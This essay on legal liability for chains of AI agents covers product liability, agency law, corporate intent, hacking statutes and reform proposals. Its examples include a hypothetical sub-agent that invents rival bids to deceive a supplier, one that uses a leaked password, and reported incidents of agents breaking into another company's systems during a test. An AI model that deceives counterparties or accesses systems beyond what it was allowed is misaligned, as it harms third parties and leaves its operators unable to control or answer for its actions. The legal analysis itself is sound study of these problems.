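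The family could sue the assistant's maker and perhaps the sub-agent's maker, since Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* lists component manufacturers among those who can be liable. Srinivasan sees another problem here, because the American doctrine on component parts assumes that someone chose the parts before selling the product. If the orchestrator picks a sub-agent during the task, it is unclear whether the orchestrator's developer "assembled" anything.

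Under the EU directive, a component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to its integration. A developer that builds an orchestrator to pick sub-agents on an open market has arguably consented to whichever ones the orchestrator picks. The developer could reply that it did not consent to a component it had never heard of. That reply seems weak if the developer could have limited the orchestrator to sub-agents it had tested, but European courts have not yet decided this.

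The directive also helps claimants who lack records. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, and if they refuse, the court presumes that the product was defective. But *Defective By Design* (Cutajar, 2026) explains that the duty covers only evidence in the defendant's possession. If no company logged the exchange between the orchestrator and the sub-agent, there may be nothing to disclose. The family could then rely on another presumption, for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, though it would still have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

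A manufacturer usually escapes liability for a defect that arose after sale, unless it came from an update within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that updated its sub-agent the night before the sub-agent deleted the photographs could not use this defence. Manufacturers can also escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but countries may remove this defence, as Finland does. A Finnish family could therefore get compensation for an accident that was nobody's fault.

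The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Many guides still give the original text's date of 9 December, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction moved it a day earlier. Member states have until 9 December to write the rules into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*.

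Many countries are late in writing the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. On 3 November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia, with Lithuania still in progress. Reed Smith is probably right about Lithuania, because it gives the number and date of the Lithuanian act. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, though its government still expected to meet the deadline. Private parties generally can't sue each other under a directive until national law includes it, so a family in a late country may have to rely on the old rules. Courts should interpret those rules in line with the new ones as far as they can.

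A second European Commission proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for claimants, including businesses such as the packaging supplier, to prove fault and causation in negligence claims involving AI. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so such claims now depend on each country's own law. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether software should count as a product.

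The table compares the packaging supplier's options.

| Route | What the supplier must prove | Main obstacle against the company | What a chain across vendors adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | A false statement, reliance on it, and the company's authority or later acceptance | Fraud needs a guilty state of mind, though cancelling the contract does not | The company may struggle to pass the loss on to whoever built the sub-agent |
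| Negligence | Duty, breach, causation and loss | Courts may find no duty to protect a negotiating opponent from financial loss | Each company can blame the others |
| Product liability | A defect, a recognised kind of damage and a causal link | The company did not make the product, and the loss is only financial | It is unclear who assembled a system that chose its own parts |

### Does the deploying company answer for everything?

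Srinivasan's most important claim is that without a record of what each agent told the next, an injured person would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no basis for dividing the fault. One could reply that the supplier doesn't have to show this, because it has the false message and knows which company it was dealing with. On this view, the company chose to let software negotiate for it, so it should answer for what the software did and work out later which vendor to pursue.

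This reply is right about the packaging case. Petrin (2026) supports it more generally, arguing that existing doctrines of corporate liability can still largely be adapted to AI, but that those which depend on a particular human's fault become harder to apply. Agency law can attribute the false bid to the company without identifying a careless person. A negligence claim requires fault, but that fault may be the company's own decision to run the system without keeping records.

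The reply works less well in other cases. If the deploying company took all reasonable care, a negligence claim against it fails, and the injured person needs to know whether some vendor was careless. If a sub-agent wiped the deploying company's own files, the company is the victim, and it can't sue itself. The deployer may also have no money, or may be a private person who asked an assistant to book a holiday and had no idea that it would use six other programs. Making her pay for everything they did would be harsh. In the earlier case where one vendor's orchestrator listed forecasts as "current offers" and another vendor's sub-agent quoted them, the company can't recover its loss from either vendor without a record of the handoff.

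Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff and a verifiable identity that links each agent to its developer. The American standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026. Engineers already have common formats for recording what agents do, but she notes that no law requires companies to use them. Logs cost money to store and may contain trade secrets or personal data, and even a complete log can leave experts unsure which step caused a failure.

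She also wants legislators to decide how several developers should share liability. One of her options is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise. That would give the developer a reason to control which sub-agents its product may choose. The presumption would be unfair where the operator picked the vendors, so the developer would need an easy way to prove that the operator had done so.

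### What contracts can and cannot move

Companies in a chain often agree in advance who will bear a loss. The vendor of the negotiating sub-agent might promise to indemnify the company, which means repaying whatever the company has to pay others because of the sub-agent. Perhaps more often, the vendor limits its liability. Suppose its terms cap any claim at one year's fees, or $6,000. If the company pays the supplier $40,000, it can recover at most $6,000 from the vendor and bears at least $34,000 itself.

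Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. If such terms also required the customer to indemnify the vendor, the customer could have to pay even when a supplier sued the vendor and won. Vendors may also make human approval of the agent's actions a condition of the contract. A customer that then skipped the approvals to save time would weaken its own claim for compensation.

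An orchestrator that hires vendors during a task can enter contracts that nobody has read. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract without human review. The orchestrator might therefore accept a new vendor's liability cap on the company's behalf seconds before the sub-agent sends its first message.

These terms don't bind the supplier, because it didn't agree to them. A contract can create duties between the company and the vendor, but it can't take away somebody else's right to sue. The EU directive goes further and doesn't let a manufacturer use any contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. Terms between vendors still affect outsiders indirectly. If the contracts put the whole loss on a small company with no insurance, the supplier may win its case but collect nothing.

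The supplier's own contract with the company may also weaken its claim. If both sides declared in it that they relied on nothing outside the written agreement, the company may use that clause against a claim about the false bid. Courts are often reluctant to let such clauses protect a deliberate fraud, so it again matters what anyone intended.

### Proposals for new rules

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt starts from problems that arise whenever people delegate. The agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, and may not be loyal. With human agents, people respond by paying for good results, monitoring the work and punishing bad results. Kolt argues that these methods may not work for AI agents, which can make decisions that are hard to interpret at a speed and scale that people can't match. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents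 visible and to support liability for what they do. Greater visibility would help the supplier's lawyers, but also expose more of what users ask their agents to do. Kolt explains more about what a liability rule needs than about how vendors should split a $40,000 loss.

Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, would look for responsibility in five layers of human choice. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* lists them as the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care people take once it is running. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide the responsibility. In the packaging case, the court would consider the vendor's reward for low prices, the company's failure to check messages and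 the manager's 10% target, among other things.

The scheme needs some adjustment for a delegation chain. The negotiating sub-agent's immediate instructions came from the orchestrator, so a court would also have to examine the orchestrator's five layers, and then those of any other agent involved. Hilbert recognises that contributions are hard to separate in a supply chain. He suggests presuming carelessness when foreseeable harm occurs, so that companies would have to prove they took adequate care. He compares the problem to American law on toxic waste, under which one polluter may have to pay for a whole clean-up. Such rules would compensate more victims, but they could also make a firm that contributed very little pay for everyone else, and small vendors might stop selling sub-agents to strangers.

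Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard drew from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them. A low-risk system with an owner is like a Pomeranian, and its owner pays for any harm. A dangerous system with an owner is like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. A widely copied open model that does little harm is like a fox, which people mostly tolerate. A dangerous system without an owner is like a wolf, and they want regulation to keep it away from anything it could damage. Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that record an agent's owner, permissions and abilities.

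The negotiating sub-agent is probably comparable to a low-risk animal such as a Pomeranian, but medieval dog owners did not have to deal with animals that could engage other people's animals to do work, as sub-agents can with other agents. The supplier could use the tag to identify the sub-agent's owner, which might save months of investigation, but the tag would not settle whether that owner, the orchestrator's developer or the company should pay. Tags also depend on people attaching them honestly, and the owners of the most dangerous systems have the most to gain by leaving them off.

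Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, would compensate victims when the defendant can't pay. Every company that deployed an agent for certain tasks would need a policy, and the supplier could claim against it. Weinstock suggests industry-funded pools, and Hilbert points to the American fund that compensates people for vaccine injuries. An insurer could also charge less to companies that filter their agents' messages. However, insurers base premiums on past losses, and there is little data on losses caused by agents. They also rely on accidents being mostly independent. If thousands of companies use the same model and an update makes it invent bids, the claims will arrive together and may bankrupt the insurer. Insurance can also make companies less careful, unless they have to pay part of each loss.

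The most radical proposal is to make AI systems legal persons. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not adopt it. Weinstock similarly suggests holding autonomous agents liable, as corporations are, when nobody can trace them to a human. This would give the victims of an ownerless system someone to sue. In the packaging case, legal personhood would do more harm than good. The legislature would have to decide whether the person was the run, the model or the role, and the vendor could make each negotiator a separate legal person with only $100 in assets, so a supplier that won its case would recover only $100. Requiring every such person to carry insurance would prevent this, but the company could buy the same insurance without making its sub-agent a person.

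## Can the law find intent when no human had it?

The packaging supplier may be able to cancel its contract without proving what anyone intended. But to win damages for fraud, it must prove a guilty state of mind, and so must a prosecutor who charges the company with fraud or with breaking into a computer. Only the negotiating sub-agent's conduct looks deceitful. The manager asked for a saving and never saw the messages, and the vendor's engineers had never heard of the supplier. If a human buyer had written the same messages, a court could have found that he meant to deceive and held his employer liable.

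A company that replaced its purchasing staff with software might escape fraud claims it would have faced before, even if its suppliers lost just as much money. This depends on which state of mind the law requires and whose mind counts.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on, separates four kinds of fault. The table gives a simplified version of each, with the manager as the example.

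| State of mind | Meaning | How the manager could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (or purpose) | She acts in order to bring about the result | She tells the system to invent a rival bid |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | She would prefer honest talks, but is practically certain that the sub-agent will lie |
| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and takes it | She has read that the sub-agent sometimes invents bids, and lets it write to suppliers unchecked |
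| Negligence | She is unaware of the risk, but should have been aware of it | She never opened the vendor's warning |

Lawyers often use "intent" to cover knowledge as well. Bob knew that his garage fire would reach Alice's car, so a court could hold that he destroyed it intentionally. Because negligence requires no awareness, most serious crimes require more than negligence.

Fraud doesn't require a planned lie. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that the company had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent. The House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or doesn't care whether it is true. The directors honestly believed what they said, so they had not committed fraud, however careless they had been. American courts apply a similar rule. The supplier might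 succeed if it could show that somebody at the company let the sub-agent make claims about rivals without caring whether they were true.

People can't always protect themselves by avoiding the facts, either. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that someone who believes a fact is very probably true, and deliberately avoids confirming it, can be treated as knowing it. This rule of "wilful blindness" could cover a director who suspected that the sub-agent was lying and told her staff to stop keeping its messages, but not one who had never thought about the matter.

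### How a company comes to have a state of mind

One method treats the state of mind of a sufficiently senior person as the company's own. British courts have applied it strictly. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price after the reduced packs had run out, because the store manager had failed to check. The House of Lords held that he was too junior for his failure to count as Tesco's. A 2023 Act extended the method to senior managers for fraud and other economic crimes, but it defines a senior manager as an individual. An orchestrator that runs purchasing for a whole company therefore falls outside the definition, even though it may have more influence than many senior managers. This method would cover the invented bid only if a human officer knew about it or was reckless, and a company can make that less likely by giving the work to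 software.

American federal courts look much further down the hierarchy. Since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction for illegal rebates, they have attributed an employee's crime and intent to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to an association formed to attract conventions to the city. The appeals court upheld the company's conviction even though his managers had told him not to take part in such pressure.

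Like the Hilton buyer, the negotiating sub-agent was doing the work it had been given, and the company got a lower price. But the American rule makes a company answer for a wrong that somebody has committed. The sub-agent is not a legal person and cannot commit one, so the court would have no guilty mind to attribute to the company.

A third method is to add up what several people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law requires for such sums. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it, and the appeals court approved this instruction. The prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, and relied partly on evidence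 that the bank had been indifferent to its duties.

Courts are much more willing to use this method to add up knowledge than dishonesty. In the English case *Armstrong v Strain* (1952), an estate agent made a false statement about a bungalow, believing it was true. The owner knew about the defects but not about the statement. The court refused to combine two honest people into one dishonest seller. It would presumably also refuse to combine the two sub-agents behind the undated quotation, although the method seems to fit that case because the research sub-agent had the date and the negotiating sub-agent made the claim.

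Software raises a further problem because the method was designed to combine what employees know. If nobody read the research sub-agent's file, a court would have to decide whether a company knows what is in a document that only its software has opened. The method also combines knowledge only within one company. The vendor's engineers may know that their product invents bids, while the manager knows that talks with this supplier are under way, but they work for different employers.

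### Looking to the programmer

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a simpler version of the problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by computer program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of market prices. The exchange began to close some customers' positions automatically by buying at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program was offering to sell one ether for about ten bitcoin when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

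Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had known it. No human at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the majority considered the state of mind of the programmer, who was also a director of B2C2. He had set the price of ten bitcoin as a protection in case the program lacked enough market data. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would ever accept an offer at that price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. It found that he had not acted with the necessary knowledge, and Quoine lost the contract claim.

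The programs in the case were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The programmer had typed in the price himself, so the court could examine a definite human decision, which the program later carried out. Nobody typed the false bid into the negotiating sub-agent. Its developers trained a model on large amounts of text and rewarded certain results, the vendor added instructions, and the orchestrator wrote the task. A court could ask what the people involved knew, but it might find that none of them had made any decision about rival bids. (Turning off random sampling would make the sub-agent technically deterministic, but its developers would be no better able to predict what it would write.) The trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

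Part of the majority's reasoning carries over better. The majority considered what the programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the contract was made, so a programmer who learns what his program is doing and leaves it running can't rely on his earlier innocence. The same could apply to a vendor that finds invented bids in its customers' records and does nothing about them.

Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. For the packaging contract, we would ask what an honest buyer would have understood from reading the messages. We can answer this even if no human read them, but the company would then be held responsible for knowledge that nobody there had.

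### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin assume that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do, and worry that companies could become immune from any law that requires intent. They treat AI programs as agents that act for human principals and create risks for others. They argue that the law should hold these agents to objective standards, and that the people and organisations that design, deploy and use them should bear the consequences. Using an AI agent instead of a person should not, in their view, lower a company's duty of care.

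Ayres and Balkin describe two kinds of objective standard. The law can presume that an actor intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, given what it knows. It can also ignore intention and either require reasonable conduct or impose strict liability. Under the first approach, a supplier will foreseeably lower its price after a message about a cheaper rival, so the law could treat the sub-agent as intending that result and hold the company responsible. Under the second, the supplier would argue that a reasonable company would have filtered out unverified bids.

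The presumption could be too harsh if a court looked only at consequences. An honest buyer who quotes an expired offer by mistake will also foreseeably get a lower price, but he has not committed fraud. If the same mistake by a sub-agent counted as fraud, the company would be worse off for using software. The words "given what it knows" can prevent this by limiting the presumption to cases where the sub-agent had information that made its claim false. That would cover a sub-agent with no rival bid on file, but not one with an undated quotation. But a court would then have to decide what information the sub-agent had and whether that information affected the message, which brings back some of the questions about its inner workings that objective standards were supposed to avoid.

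The second approach avoids those questions, but it gives the supplier a claim for carelessness rather than fraud, and a legislature would first have to create the duty on which that claim depends. The approach is also harder to justify for serious crimes, where a person could be imprisoned, rather than a company made to pay, for something a reasonable company would have prevented.

### Treating some artificial conduct as intentional

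In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's centre for legal informatics, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose keeping intent but changing what the law looks for. They argue that intent in contract, tort, corporate and criminal law has never been simply a description of someone's mental state. Courts infer it from conduct, attribute it from one party to another and sometimes rely on fictions, because intent helps them decide which acts have legal effect, who deserves blame and who should carry a risk. If intent serves these purposes for companies, it could serve them for AI agents too.

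Their framework separates three questions: whether an AI system has legal status, who its conduct should be attributed to, and how to govern it. They would not give AI systems legal personhood, and they would use existing rules to attribute conduct to principals, employers and companies. A court would then weigh several factors to decide whether to treat particular conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They support this with experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and developed strategies that nobody had given them.

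The invented bid could therefore count as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another. A court might treat it as deliberate when deciding whether the company can rely on a contract clause that doesn't protect fraud, because the supplier only wants its money back. It could require much more before convicting the company of a crime. The supplier might use Ward and colleagues' test to support its case, by checking whether the false bid disappears once the low price is guaranteed.

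Gervais and Nay are right that courts never observe intent directly. But a jury that infers intent from a forged invoice usually believes that the forger had a certain state of mind, and he can try to prove that he didn't. If "intent" becomes a label for conduct that the law has reasons to penalise, it isn't clear what a company could say in its defence. Their use of employers' liability also extends current law, because that doctrine requires an employee who has committed a wrong. Their proposal still handles the Hilton comparison better than the others, because the company would be treated the same whether a person or a program threatened the supplier.

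### What the 2026 intrusions did to hacking law

The dispute became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his remark and the views of lawyers who doubt that prosecutors could use it.

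The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, or no fault about it at all, but they still require intentional access. The Justice Department tells prosecutors that they must be ready to prove the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. No human at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only afterwards. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present law.

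Ohm's comparison works because American companies answer for their employees' crimes. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to help a test succeed, his intent could have counted as the company's, even if his managers had forbidden it. Replacing the employee with an AI agent removes the only person with criminal intent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, doesn't solve this problem. According to Forkast's *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously*, the order prioritizes prosecutions for misuse of AI but targets people who use agents to access data unlawfully.

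Private claimants face a similar obstacle. The CFAA lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000, but Dickinson Wright notes that it and comparable state laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over the company's claims that its products are safe. Cases about what a company told its customers have an advantage on the question of intent, because humans at the company chose the words.

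### Who "accesses" a website?

A court has to decide who accessed a computer before it can ask whether the access was intentional. A federal appeals court considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) says it was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents and the CFAA. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon complained that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a trial judge had barred this in March, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity even if the customers had.

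The trial judge's view had some support in an earlier case about Facebook. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the 2016 ruling that a website may shut out another company even if users have willingly given that company their passwords, and that continuing after a letter of objection is unauthorised access. In Perplexity's case, the appeals court held that the company was probably not accessing Amazon's computers, because its users were. The court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court lifted the ban and sent the case back to the trial judge, so it ruled only on Amazon's chances of winning and did not give a final judgment.

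The ruling suits a shopper who tells a tool to find an item on a site where she has an account. She wants to visit the site, so the same person intends the access and carries it out. A delegation chain can separate the access from the intent. Suppose the negotiating sub-agent finds a leaked password and uses it to read the packaging supplier's internal price list. If the manager counts as the user, she may have accessed the supplier's computer without knowing that it existed. The vendor might be responsible for the access instead, but its engineers didn't know about the computer either. *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges noted the limits of their holding, and a case like this seems well outside the facts before them.

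OpenAI would gain less from the ruling than Perplexity did. In July it was running its own agents for its own test, so there was no customer a court could attribute the access to. The ruling matters for the nonprofit's suit because it also covers California's hacking law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. But even if a court finds that OpenAI itself accessed Hugging Face, the claimant still has to show that OpenAI did so knowingly.

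### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would change the required state of mind. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop offenders. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal.

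Under this description, an operator need only intend to run the agent, which nearly every operator does. The word "recklessly" is harder to apply. If it refers to the agent, a court must decide whether software was aware of a risk and disregarded it, which reopens the dispute about artificial minds. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's own summary, which instead refers to users who deploy agents "in a reckless way". That wording would be much easier to apply, because a court can examine what the operator knew and which checks it skipped.

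The standard for developers is closer to negligence, since "had reason to know" covers people who didn't know. Almost any developer of a capable programming agent has reason to know that it could hack something, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said the bill would threaten the heads of AI companies with prison, which is a severe punishment for overlooking a risk. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a congressional event in October warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent broke the law. They also noted that some criminal statutes already accept recklessness as sufficient.

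The bill would not help the packaging supplier, because lying about a rival's price is not hacking. California's AB 316 does not establish the missing intent either, because it only removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously.

### A single lie and a known habit

A company's state of mind also depends on earlier incidents. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents broke into another's systems could plausibly say it hadn't known they might. He thinks that after the second, third or fourth incident, the next one is at least "knowing".

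He is probably right about recklessness, but knowledge requires a developer to be practically certain that its own agents will break in, and reading about earlier break-ins only makes it aware of a risk. If agents in those incidents broke out because their tasks were impossible and they could leave each other messages, a developer that runs the same kind of test again is taking a risk it understands. A company that uses a single agent to sort its invoices may have learned very little about its own risk from the same reports.

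A stable tendency can bring a company closer to certainty. Take the earlier sub-agent that lied in one negotiation out of 200, and assume that the lies are independent of each other. The chance of at least one lie in 2,000 negotiations is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰⁰

which is more than 99.99%. A company that knows the rate is practically certain that some supplier will hear a lie, although for any one supplier in a single negotiation the chance is 0.5%. American tort law is wary of calling this intent. The builder of a long bridge may be nearly sure that some worker will die, and we don't say that the builder intends the death. The Restatement (Third) of Torts therefore advises courts to find intent through near-certainty only when the harm threatens a particular victim or somebody in a small, localised group. The packaging company would usually fall outside this rule, though it could still be reckless.

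An erratic act supports a much weaker case against the company. If the sub-agent had been honest in thousands of varied tests and lied once for no discoverable reason, nobody at the company was aware of a substantial risk, so nobody was reckless. The company might be negligent if it had tested the sub-agent with only one wording, or had accepted an update without retesting. The same lie could therefore be evidence of recklessness at one company and an accident at another, depending on what each knew about the sub-agent.

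This gives companies a reason not to find out whether their products lie. A vendor that tests its product and finds one lie in 200 has produced the evidence needed for a fraud claim, while a competitor that never tests can say it didn't know. Wilful blindness applies to the competitor only if it already suspected the truth. A "reason to know" standard removes most of the advantage, because courts would then judge the competitor by what ordinary testing would have shown. Lawmakers who want to keep recklessness as the standard for serious crimes could get a similar result by passing a separate rule that requires testing. A company that skipped the tests would then have broken that rule, whatever its sub-agent went on to do.
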